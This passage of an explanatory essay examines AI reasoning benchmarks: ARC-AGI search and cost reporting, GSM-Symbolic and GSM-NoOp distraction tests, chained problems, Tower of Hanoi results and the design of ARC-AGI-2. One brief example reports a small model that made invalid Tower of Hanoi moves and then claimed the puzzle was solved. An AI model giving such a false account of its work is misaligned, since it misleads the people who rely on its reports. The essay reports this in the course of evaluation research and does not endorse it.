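| March 2025 | about $600 | $200 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

The December 2025 figures are probably the best to use, because o3-pro is more similar to the preview than o1-pro is. They are estimates of what a customer would have paid, and OpenAI's own costs may have been quite different. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so at its lower setting the preview cost roughly five times as much as a person, and at its higher setting roughly 900 times as much.

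### Whether search counts as reasoning

In its post about o1, ARC Prize argues that sampling doesn't deserve much credit. It points out that accuracy rose with the logarithm of compute for both o1 and Greenblatt's system, and that any brute-force search produces a similar curve. A system that eventually finds the right answer might look intelligent, ARC Prize writes, "but not if it needs 100 guesses first". People solve ARC puzzles by seeing a handful of possible rules and checking them.

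Ord examined this comparison in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). Exponentially rising compute is characteristic of brute force, but some sophisticated methods require it too, so the shape of the curve does not show whether a method is brute force. A better method should produce a steeper curve or level off at a higher score. In chess programs, for example, alpha-beta pruning skips moves that cannot affect the result. The computation still grows exponentially with the number of moves the program looks ahead, but the exponent is halved. Ord thought that o3 was probably more efficient than o1, but the published results could not confirm it because nobody had tested the two models at the same cost.

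Chollet's position is more favourable to search than the comparison with brute force suggests. In remarks quoted in the discussion of Greenblatt's post, Chollet describes the number of possible programs as the main obstacle and a language model's "intuition" as the best way around it. The model identifies a promising region, which leaves much less to search. Chollet had proposed this combination when releasing ARC in 2019, and could therefore see Greenblatt's result as support for it. In this view, the result is little evidence of what a language model can do by itself.

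Chollet gave o3 more credit, writing that its scores did not come from brute-force compute alone and that no amount of compute would have got GPT-4 to the same scores. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, with another model scoring how promising each one is. If so, its "programs" are instructions in ordinary language. A computer can't run them on the demonstration pairs as it can run Python, so the scoring model may accept a bad one.

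Pfister and Jud start from the same description of o3 but reach a much less favourable conclusion. They argue that o3 got its score through mass trialling, using enormous computing power to exploit the unlimited checks that ARC's format allows without penalty. Few practical problems offer such checks. A robot can rehearse picking up a cup in a simulation, but only if somebody already understands the situation well enough to simulate it. Success at mass trialling is therefore poor evidence that a system can handle unfamiliar problems.

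They propose testing systems in varied simulated worlds instead, such as a planet in a universe with four dimensions. A system would never enter the same world twice, and its score would depend on how efficiently it achieved its goals.

Pfister and Jud's criticism fits Greenblatt's system, which could not have chosen among thousands of programs without the demonstration pairs. It is less convincing for o3. They treat it as established that o3 searches, but their evidence is Chollet's account, which he presented as speculation. The preview also scored 75.7% with only six samples, too few to count as mass trialling unless most of the trials took place inside the chains of thought. The model could have checked candidate solutions there by working through the demonstrations in words, though less reliably than by running code. Their broader point, that ARC does not test what a system does when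 mistakes have serious consequences, holds regardless of how o3 works.

Greenblatt defends guided search with three claims that cannot all be true:

- Solving half of these puzzles takes at least a little learning on each one.
- Choosing among some 6,000 programs is not what people normally mean by learning.
- Language models never learn anything while answering.

Greenblatt accepts the first two and rejects the third. He argues that even thousands of random Python programs would be useless, so GPT-4o must have picked up something about each rule from its demonstrations. With 100 options for each symbol, there are 10^80 possible 40-symbol programs. Many may do the same thing, but 8,000 random draws would still have practically no chance of finding one that works. GPT-4o therefore did nearly all of the narrowing down before the checker ran any programs.

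It is less clear that the narrowing down was learning. One reader replied on Redwood Research's blog that if the model already had the necessary abstractions, it was only guessing how to refine them, not learning them from the puzzle. Others gave much of the credit to Greenblatt, who had redrawn the grids as text and written different prompts for different kinds of puzzle. Greenblatt compared this work to teaching a student or helping someone with poor eyesight, and thought the reasoning was still GPT-4o's.

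Another sceptic said that 5,000 programs per puzzle looked more like luck than reasoning, and asked for a result with fewer than 500. An updated version of the system then scored 36% with about 256, which changed the sceptic's view only slightly. The test was reasonable, because if a system needs fewer attempts to reach the same score, more of its success must come from the quality of its guesses.

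Greenblatt thinks people also sample possible solutions but need fewer, so the difference is one of degree. This seems right as a description of the search, but Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account the knowledge and practice behind each guess. GPT-4o had far more of both than a person does, so it could guess well even if it didn't learn efficiently.

### Reporting the cost with the score

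If more attempts keep raising the score, the score alone is a poor measure of the method. Chollet and colleagues conclude that a score must now be attributed to a method and its compute budget together. After the o3 preview, ARC Prize began requiring cost figures with reported results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots performance against cost per task and shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The o3 preview run that scored 87.5% does not qualify because it cost an estimated $456,000 for 100 puzzles.

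This makes expensive search easy to spot, but prices can change even when the method doesn't. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% for what the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called "the very same model", so the same work cost a fifth as much per task. Such changes can matter a lot when there is a fixed cost limit. The preview's run with six samples qualified for the public leaderboard in December 2024 at about $2,000 for the 100 semi-private puzzles, but it would have cost about $20,000 at the prices ARC Prize assumed three months later.

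Costs also fell much faster than Ord had expected. In January 2025, Ord estimated that the o3 preview's higher setting would take about five years to become a thousand times cheaper and so competitive with people. Less than a year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at roughly 1/390 of the preview's cost, according to OpenAI figures in The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. Measured against the preview's $4,560 per puzzle, that is about $12. Greenblatt had objected to strict compute limits because they exclude expensive solutions from the leaderboard, and these can be an early warning of cheap ones.

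A fall in cost per task can mean either that a system needs fewer guesses or only that each guess is cheaper. Counting samples or tokens would avoid the effect of price changes, but a sample can be a short program or a 56,000-token chain of thought, and a token takes more computation in a large model than in a small one. ARC-AGI-3 later counted the actions a system takes in a game instead.

Cost per task also leaves out the cost of preparing for the test, an omission that Pfister and Jud had criticised in ARC's compute limits. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that the company Poetiq scored over 40% on ARC-AGI-1 for less than a cent per puzzle. That price excludes the cost of training GPT-OSS-120B, the existing language model that Poetiq's system used. The 67 cents in Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* includes training,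 because the small network is trained from scratch at test time.

The Decoder also writes that laboratories now tune their systems to ARC's "specific logic". A developer who does this can replace expensive search with training on similar puzzles, which lowers the cost per task even if the system gets no better at kinds of puzzles it wasn't trained on.

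## 2023 to 2026: word problems with irrelevant facts and extra steps

Developers can prepare a model for arithmetic word problems as well as for grid puzzles, sometimes without meaning to. The best-known set, GSM8K, has more than 8,000 grade-school questions that need only the four basic operations. Its 1,319 test questions and their answers have been public since 2021, so a language model may have read them during training.

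Designers tried to fix the test by adding irrelevant facts and making the solutions longer. They could also produce new questions easily, because a program can change the names and numbers in a word problem and recalculate the answer.

### Fresh versions of old questions

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. Suppose a question says Ana has 12 marbles and gives a third of them to Ben. The template replaces both names and the number 12 with variables, and requires the new number to be divisible by three so nobody receives part of a marble. A program filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions.

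A model should do worse on the new versions if it has memorised the original answers, but not if it has learned how to solve the questions. Most of the 25 models tested in 2024 did somewhat worse. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88% to 82.1% and Gemma2-9b-it from 87% to 79.1%, but GPT-4o scored about 95% on both sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some test questions had leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that the models were imitating solution steps from their training and could not reason logically.

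Critics objected that most of these drops were too small to support that conclusion. A model that answers 88 of 100 original questions correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy from 80% to 93%, a range that includes 82.1%. When ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested the models one by one, only three did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Together, the results gave weak evidence of a general drop.

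The new questions also tended to have larger numbers. In one template, the original question has 62 toys, but the program picks a total between 100 and 500. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this question right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the originals, and 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point difference is for a single question, but it is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points.

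Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, confirmed that the numbers were larger across the whole dataset. They reran 20 of the models and controlled for differences in question difficulty. Only eight models' scores changed significantly, and four of those changes were no longer significant after the researchers accounted for the size of the numbers. They could attribute the change purely to learned patterns in only two models.

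Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions, which treat each answer as the toss of a weighted coin. But they argued that a solver that understands a question should get it right every time, whatever the people in it are called. Gemma2-9b did not, even when only the names changed. The test with new names is the more convincing one because it leaves the arithmetic unchanged. It shows that the model's method is unreliable, but not necessarily that the method is memorised.

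### An irrelevant sentence before the question

A model that combines all the numbers in a word problem in a familiar way can still answer correctly when the names and numbers change, but adding an irrelevant fact can make it fail.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, built a test called GSM-IC on this idea. They took 100 fairly easy GSM8K problems and added one irrelevant sentence to each, just before the question. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the solver has to give Jessica's age now. The added sentence says that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. (This would make him 14 when Claire was born, but Jessica is still 24.)

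The irrelevant sentences varied in topic, in whether they mentioned someone connected with the original characters, and in the size of their numbers. The different combinations produced 58,052 problems, and the researchers tested two OpenAI models, Codex and GPT-3.5, on 4,000 of them. When the models worked step by step, the irrelevant sentence lowered Codex's score from 95% to 72.4% and GPT-3.5's from 80% to 68.4%. The table shows how much some simple remedies helped Codex.

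| Codex, working step by step | Score |
|---|---|
| Original problems | 95.0% |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 72.4% |
| The same, with a solved example that also has an irrelevant sentence | 76.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to feel free to ignore irrelevant information | 77.8% |
| The same, with a majority vote over 20 answers | 88.1% |

Irrelevant sentences did more harm when they were on the problem's topic. Codex scored 63.1% with these and 80.7% with off-topic sentences, such as a remark about someone's shoe size. Codex sometimes made a mistake without using the irrelevant number. In a problem about the yearly cost of soap, a sentence about a neighbour's shampoo caused Codex to leave out the fact that each bar lasted two months, and it answered $96 instead of $48.

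At least one of Codex's 20 answers was right for 99.7% of the problems, so it could solve nearly all of them, but not reliably. Without voting, it solved only 6 of the 100 original problems with every irrelevant sentence tried. Voting raised this to 30.

### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues made the irrelevant facts harder to dismiss in a variant called GSM-NoOp, short for "no operation". In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because size doesn't affect the count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

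The drops were much larger than those from new names and numbers:

| Model (2024) | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Chance cannot explain these results. The ICLR Blogposts analysis dismissed most of the earlier drops, but found that all 25 models did significantly worse on NoOp. Llama3-8B's score hardly changed when the researchers first showed it eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, although some weaker models improved a lot.

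### Whether a person would ignore the clause

People usually mention a detail because they think it matters. If a maths question says that five kiwis were small, a reader may reasonably suspect that the writer wants them left out. In that case, subtracting them is a mistake about the writer's intention, not about arithmetic or logic. The study includes no human scores, so it doesn't show how often people make the same mistake. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children and even some adults less accurate.

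The objection is stronger for some NoOp questions than for others. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but the word "if" makes it sound like part of the calculation. Another gives current prices, asks what Liam should pay now, and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took 10% off, although this question has little ambiguity.

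*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested the objection on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in March 2026. Apple had not released the NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 used the published examples as a guide to write new clauses meant to be irrelevant for 945 questions. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and approved only 117. One approved clause offered a discount on orders of 50 or more, but the order in the question was smaller. A rejected clause reclassified three of a basketball player's shots from three points to two, which could well change the total.

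On the full set, scores fell about as much as they had in 2024. On the approved questions, they fell by two points at most, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. This held for GPT-4o, in the same version that was current when the Apple study came out, so the difference must come from the questions and not from progress in the models.

But the filter may have made the test too easy. Along with ambiguous clauses, GPT-5.5 may have rejected irrelevant ones that confuse language models, which a test of distraction needs. A second AI judge approved 36% of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the two agreed poorly on individual clauses. The drops also disappeared on the clauses the second judge approved, which makes the result more credible. The rerun is good evidence that current models ignore clearly irrelevant facts in school arithmetic. But because nobody else has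 the original NoOp questions, it can't show how much of the 2024 drop came from ambiguity.

Results from other tests are less reassuring. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, generated problems with precisely controlled irrelevant facts. These facts still led models to choose wrong solution steps and make arithmetic errors. Training on strong distractors made models more robust, even on unfamiliar kinds of problem. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) added noise to the tasks of AI agents that use software tools. In most settings, models that reason at length were less robust than models that do not. The reasoning models often failed to filter out the noise and produced explanations that made it seem sensible. A reader who subtracts the kiwis makes the same mistake of treating everything in the problem as relevant.

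### How small errors add up

Adding steps makes a problem harder for any solver that sometimes makes mistakes. If a solver gets each step right with probability p, and a single error spoils the answer, it solves an n-step problem with probability p^n. A solver that is 99% reliable on each step has about an 82% chance of solving a 20-step problem.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 127 steps | 1,023 steps |
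|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 28% | almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 88% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the solver never corrects them. A solver that checks its work will do better, and one that loses track in long solutions will do worse. Even so, the table shows that a falling score alone does not prove the solver used a shortcut, because a solver with the right method and a small error rate would also fail on long enough problems.

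Mirzadeh and colleagues also lengthened their questions by adding clauses that change the answer. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the cost to $24. A second clause also takes 25% off any bill over $10, which brings it to $18.

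Adding two clauses to each problem cut Gemma2-9b-it's score from 79.1% to 41.8%. The researchers took such steep drops as a sign of pattern-matching. The ICLR Blogposts analysis replied that more operations would lower the score even if the reasoning were perfect. That is true in principle, but arithmetic errors are too rare to explain a drop this large. On these questions, 97.1% of the equations Gemma2-9b-it wrote were correct, so it would get through ten equations without an error about 75% of the time. Most of its failures must have come from setting up the calculation wrongly, perhaps because the new clauses were harder as well as more numerous.

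The best models of 2024 did much better. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% on the shorter questions to 88% on the longer ones, while o1-preview's rose slightly, to 94%.

### Chaining two problems together

A fairer test of depth compares a model's score with the score its own error rate predicts. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison by joining GSM8K questions into 1,200 pairs, in which the answer to the first supplies a number in the second.

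In the first question of one pair, a third of the world's 27 unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. The number of female Scottish unicorns, six, is called X. In the second question, Peter's locker holds X cubic inches. It is a quarter the size of Zack's locker, and Zack's is half the size of Timothy's, so Zack's holds 24 cubic inches and Timothy's holds 48.

A model that solves 90% of the first questions and 90% of the second ones separately should solve about 81% of the pairs. Most models scored lower than this calculation predicted. The shortfall was 2 to 12 times larger for cheap models than for expensive ones from the same families. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved over 80% of a set of secondary-school competition problems but less than 60% of the pairs.

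Some models missed details in the first question just because a second one followed it. Others solved the first question but made mistakes in the second, mainly when it depended on the first answer. Leaked answers were not the main cause of these errors, since most models did about equally well when the researchers changed a number in a single question.

Hosseini and colleagues also trained the 27-billion-parameter Gemma2 further on GSM8K. At first, its scores rose on both single questions and pairs. With more training, its score on single questions kept rising while its score on pairs fell. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a low score alone, because the model's test score rose even as it got worse at combining the skills the test is supposed to measure.

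### Problems of any length

GSM8K has too few long questions to study depth in detail. Most need three or four operations, and only 26 of the test questions need exactly eight. In *GSM-∞*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that generates problems of any length.

The program starts with a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity helps determine another. If tomatoes cost a dollar and eggs cost twice as much, an arrow leads from the price of tomatoes to the price of eggs. The program picks one quantity to ask about and counts the operations needed to calculate it. It can then select problems with exactly the number of operations the experimenter wants and turn the graph into sentences.

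The program adds irrelevant facts by attaching new quantities to the graph with arrows that only point away from the original ones. For instance, it might add that bread costs three dollars more than eggs. The price of bread depends on the price of eggs, but it isn't needed to work out what eggs cost. This avoids much of the ambiguity of the kiwi problem, because the extra sentence defines a separate quantity instead of seeming to correct the one in the question. The extra facts are also hard to filter out by topic. Software that selects the passages most relevant to a question could not separate them from the necessary facts.

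The researchers tested 17 models on problems without irrelevant facts and ten on problems with them. Accuracy fell smoothly as the number of operations grew, and fell faster when the text was longer. Models that reason at length did far better than the others on the problems without irrelevant facts. DeepSeek-R1's average score across difficulty levels was nearly four times the previous best. Accuracy rose only linearly while the computation for sampling more answers grew exponentially, as happened when Greenblatt sampled programs for ARC.

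Compounding errors would produce a smooth decline, so the curves don't show whether the models used shortcuts. But if the error rate per step were constant, accuracy would drop most steeply at the start. Many of the curves instead stayed high for a while and then fell sharply, which suggests that models became less reliable at each step as the problems grew.

### Tower of Hanoi and the "collapse" of reasoning models

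Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) extended the argument about depth to puzzles with much longer solutions. The best-known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver must move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so seven disks need 127 moves and ten need 1,023.

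Reasoning models solved small versions but failed almost completely beyond about eight disks. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they also wrote less once the puzzles became too hard for them. The Apple researchers concluded that the models had not learned a general method.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the test measured the ability to write out very long answers rather than the ability to reason. Fifteen disks need 32,767 moves, which would exceed many models' output limits. It also pointed out that some of the larger River Crossing puzzles, another part of the test, had no solution, so a model could only fail them. It reported that when models including Claude Opus 4 and o3 were asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

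That result shows the models could produce the correct method, but it is weak evidence that they worked it out, because the program is a standard exercise in programming textbooks. Output limits also poorly explain the failures at eight disks. At ten tokens per move, the 255 moves would take only about 2,600 tokens, although a model may write them out more than once while it reasons.

Compounding errors explain more of the collapse on this puzzle. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks, the rate expected of a solver that gets each move right 99.3% of the time. The same solver would succeed about 43% of the time with seven disks and 3% with nine. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so the success rate appears to collapse suddenly even when the error rate per move is constant.

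*The Illusion of Thinking* offers two arguments against this explanation. One is that R1 still collapsed at eight disks when the researchers removed the randomness from its choice of words. This rules out unlucky sampling, but a model can make mistakes without any randomness. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small model without extended reasoning. With seven disks, it made 22 correct moves, then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It went on to make more invalid moves and reported that the puzzle was solved.

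The other argument, that models also failed at a River Crossing puzzle, is better. That puzzle takes only 11 moves, about a tenth as many as a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. A model making independent errors would have to get about a third of its moves wrong to fail so short a puzzle 99% of the time. The puzzle evidently has a solution, and the solution is short enough to fit within any output limit. The reply's own point that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty helps explain the contrast between the two puzzles. Someone who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi never has to choose between moves, whereas other puzzles require the solver to compare several possibilities and plan ahead. The short River Crossing puzzle is therefore stronger evidence of a weakness in the reasoning of 2025 models than the Tower of Hanoi is.

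## March 2025: how ARC-AGI-2 was built to resist search

Chollet and colleagues also planned longer solutions for a second generation of ARC puzzles, which they began working on in late 2021 and released as ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. They kept the format, so existing solvers could run on the new puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training puzzles and public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each.

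To make search less effective, the designers discarded puzzles that earlier programs had solved and wrote new ones whose rules are harder to find by trying candidates.

### Which puzzles the designers discarded

According to the launch announcement (ARC Prize, 2025), the designers targeted search by removing from the evaluation sets every puzzle that any program had solved in the 2020 contest. The entries in that contest had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles. According to *Data Understanding*, a contestant's notes on the new data, the designers also removed evaluation puzzles that overlapped with training puzzles. Almost all of the old ARC-AGI-1 puzzles are in the new training set.

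The first of these filters depends on what the programs of 2020 could do. It would have kept a puzzle that search could solve with one more primitive or ten times the running time.

Reviewers then compared the remaining puzzles side by side and looked for pairs that a single program would probably solve. They discussed each suspected pair and made sure that the final puzzles did not overlap, so a program written for one puzzle should not solve another. But the reviewers compared only whole programs. Two puzzles can still share a step, such as resizing an object, so useful primitives can recur, as can the concepts that a network learns from training puzzles.

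The contest rules also changed. In 2020, contestants could tune their programs to the same 100 puzzles that decided the prize. In the 2025 contest, the running leaderboard used the semi-private puzzles, and the organisers calculated scores on the private ones only after entries had closed. A program had 12 hours to solve both sets on four graphics processors, an average of three minutes per puzzle.

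### Larger grids with more in them

Chollet and colleagues write that the new puzzles generally have larger grids, more objects and more concepts than the old ones. This slows a search program down, because each candidate takes longer to run and there are more ways to choose which objects to change. Going from three objects to ten raises the number of combinations a rule could apply to from eight to 1,024.

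More objects can also help a search program eliminate false rules. If the correct rule is to pick the largest object, a candidate program that picks the leftmost instead will pass, on average, a third of demonstrations with three randomly placed objects, but only a tenth of those with ten.

Networks that predict the output directly don't get this benefit. Suppose a network gets each cell right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. It will get a 100-cell grid entirely right about 90% of the time, but a full-sized 900-cell grid only about 41% of the time. Larger grids can therefore lower a network's score even if the rules are no harder.

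### Several rules at once

The designers mainly wanted to make solvers combine familiar ideas in new ways. Combinations are hard to search because the demonstration pairs show only the start and end of a transformation. If a rule has three steps, a program usually can't confirm the first step until it has found the other two. With 150 primitives, checking each step separately would take at most 450 trials, while checking only complete chains could take 3.4 million. Systems that use language models to propose programs face the same growth. Vahdati and colleagues report that one of them, ConceptSearch, generates 400 candidates for a two-step transformation and 8,000 for a three-step one.

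One of the four design patterns Chollet and colleagues describe combines several interacting rules. In puzzle 898e7135, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed rectangle, resize the coloured objects, and put each one into the hole of the same shape. A program like icecuber is likely to struggle with this because its functions each process a whole grid, while the puzzle requires comparing individual objects with individual holes.

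A system that has learned to recognise cropping puzzles would also solve only part of the puzzle. It could produce a grid of the right size with the frame in the right place, but it would leave the holes empty, so the answer would score nothing even with many cells correct. Cropping alone is therefore a near-miss rule, though it doesn't fit the demonstration outputs, where the holes are filled.

### Steps that depend on earlier results

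In puzzle cbebaa4b, the solver places objects one after another, and the position and orientation of each depend on the one before. Chollet and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to predict where an object goes without first placing all the earlier ones.

A search program needs a loop for this kind of rule, such as "attach the next object until none are left". If its language has only fixed chains of operations, it may need a longer chain for every extra object, and a chain that fits a grid with four objects will fail on one with six. If the language has a suitable loop, the program can be short, so the number of placements is a poor guide to how hard the puzzle is to solve by search.

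If a network predicts the grid directly, one misplaced object shifts all the later ones, so errors compound as they do in long word problems. A plausible, almost correct rule is to place each object in a fixed position relative to the last, which could work for the first few objects but fail when the chain changes direction.

### Rules that change with the context

In puzzle b5ca7ac4, the solver must separate out some shapes and stack them at the left or right side of the grid, depending on the colour of each shape's outline. The following miniature, invented for illustration, has the same kind of rule. Each grid is one row high, 0 is an empty cell, and objects slide left if they have colour 3 and right if they have colour 5.

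| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0 0 3 3 0 | 3 3 0 0 0 |
| Pair 2 | 0 5 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 5 |
| Pair 3 | 0 3 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 0 0 |
| Test | 0 5 5 0 0 | 0 0 0 5 5 |

A system that has learned from other puzzles that objects often slide to one side might slide everything left and answer 5 5 0 0 0. That rule reproduces two of the three demonstration outputs. Another near-miss rule, "two-cell objects go left and single cells go right", fits the first two pairs and gives the same wrong answer. The third pair rules out this second rule, so the puzzle is fair, but a search program can also use that pair to reject it.

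The program also needs some form of "if" to express the right rule. Suppose it can test 20 possible cues, and each branch of the "if" can be any of 150 operations. That gives 20 × 150 × 150 = 450,000 programs, which take 45 seconds to try at 10,000 a second. If each branch needs two operations, there are about ten billion programs, which take nearly 12 days. A better-designed search could avoid most of this work by grouping the objects by where they end up and finding a rule for each group separately.

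### Symbols that the puzzle defines

In puzzle e3721c99, coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key. The solver counts the holes in each of the other shapes, finds the rectangle with the same number of holes, and colours the shape to match.

A rule that treats the key as fixed, such as "make shapes with two holes red", is a near miss because it works only if the two-holed rectangle in the key is red. A general program has to read the key from the grid by counting holes, matching the counts and looking up the colour. A list of primitives such as "rotate" or "recolour everything red" does not include these steps.

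When ARC Prize gave reasoning models puzzles like this, the models looked for symmetry, tried mirroring, and even recognised which elements were connected, but did not treat the rectangles as having a meaning. Those attempts are reasonable guesses for a system that has learned which transformations recur in ARC-AGI-1. The models consistently solved puzzles with only one or a few rules that applied to the whole grid. The examples in the announcement overstate the weakness, though, because ARC Prize chose puzzles that no leading reasoning model had solved.

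### Near-miss rules as a by-product

Vahdati and colleagues say wrong solutions are plausible because the designers constructed the puzzles carefully. However, Chollet and colleagues don't describe adding near-miss rules or checking which ones fit the demonstrations, as Nguyen and Trinh did with their generated puzzles. Near misses may instead result from the design patterns, since leaving out one rule in a puzzle that combines several often produces a mostly correct grid.

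Exact checking also makes search programs vulnerable to mistakes in the puzzles. During testing, the designers found wrong cells in a few demonstration pairs. People ignored these mistakes and solved the puzzles anyway, but a search program that accepts only perfect matches would have rejected the right rule. The designers corrected the mistakes they found.

The four patterns could themselves become regularities. Anyone who reads the published examples knows to expect keys, conditions and chains of placements in the hidden puzzles, and can write primitives or training puzzles for them.

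### How 407 people did

Chollet and colleagues tested the puzzles on 407 people in a conference room between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. They made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test pairs and solved 62%, with a median time of 2.3 minutes per attempt. Their performance was not clearly related to occupation or self-reported experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles.

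About nine or ten people tried each puzzle, according to Chollet and colleagues, who kept only the puzzles that at least two people could solve. The set is "100% solvable" in that sense, but this figure, like the 49% for the programs of 2020, pools the successes of many solvers and is not an average person's score.

Several other figures describe people's performance on ARC-AGI-2, and they count different things:

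| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of evaluation puzzles that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Success rate on the selected puzzles, averaged by puzzle |
| 66% | Success rate on test pairs, across all attempts at the selected puzzles |
| 62% | Success rate on all the test pairs people tried, including those from rejected puzzles |
| 60% | Average for people in the launch announcement |

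ARC Prize's data documentation, *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, also gives 66% as the average human accuracy on the public evaluation puzzles. The designers matched average human accuracy across the three evaluation sets to within one percentage point, which would put the semi-private average at roughly 66% too.

*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a critique of how ARC Prize presents these figures, estimates the semi-private average at 53% or lower. The estimate divides an average of about 4.8 solvers per semi-private puzzle, read from a published chart, by nine or more attempts. But Chollet and colleagues write that between two and ten people tried each of the final puzzles. If the semi-private puzzles averaged just over seven attempts, 4.8 solvers would be consistent with 66%.

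The critique is right that 100% is a misleading baseline for judging a single AI system. The 98% that ARC Prize lists for people on ARC-AGI-1 is one person's score on a whole set of puzzles, whereas nobody is known to have solved the entire ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set. A puzzle also qualified for inclusion if two people solved at least one of its test inputs, but an AI system gets full credit only for solving them all. This makes no difference for most puzzles, because 68% of those tested had only one test input.

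The critique suggests that some difficult puzzles may have passed by luck. If each person has a one-in-nine chance of solving a puzzle and nine people try it, at least two will succeed about 26% of the time. The critique also suggests that other puzzles may have more than one reasonable answer. It argues that even an ideal solver would average only 50% on a puzzle with two equally good answers, but this overlooks the second attempt, which lets the solver submit both.

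The low averages may also partly reflect participants skipping hard puzzles. Participants earned more by solving more puzzles in the time available, so they had a reason to skip the hard ones, and Chollet and colleagues counted any puzzle viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt. A patient person could probably score higher than 60%, though the experiment can't show how much higher.

### The first scores

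As of May 2025, the systems that had done well on ARC-AGI-1 solved almost none of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues report the following scores on each benchmark's semi-private puzzles. The last column shows the second score divided by the first.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARChitects (2024 contest) | 56.0% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
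| o4-mini (medium) | 41.8% | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| o3-mini (high) | 34.5% | 3.0% | 8.7% |
| o1-pro (low) | 23.3% | 0.9% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 (8K) | 21.2% | 0.9% | 4.2% |
| Icecuber (2020 contest) | 17.0% | 1.6% | 9.4% |

On ARC-AGI-1, o3 scored 36 points higher than icecuber. On ARC-AGI-2, the gap was 1.4 points, or less than two puzzles out of 120. Chollet and colleagues do not generally treat scores below 5% as meaningful, because crude rules that happen to fit can score that high. The table therefore can't show whether the redesign hurt search more than it hurt reasoning models or trained networks. If anything, icecuber kept a slightly larger share of its old score than the others did.

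More computation might still have helped. At the launch, ARC Prize estimated that the o3 preview would score about 4% at its lower computation setting and perhaps 15% to 20% at its higher one, at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* notes that the versions of the released o3 with the most computation failed to answer the large majority of puzzles, so their results could not show whether more computation helped.

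### How much of the fall comes from selection

Removing the puzzles that search had solved lowers search scores automatically. If the designers had only deleted the 49 solved puzzles from a set of 100, icecuber would have scored zero on the remaining 51, because every puzzle it could solve was among the 49. Those 51 puzzles would be no deeper or more complex than before, and the score would provide no new information about icecuber.

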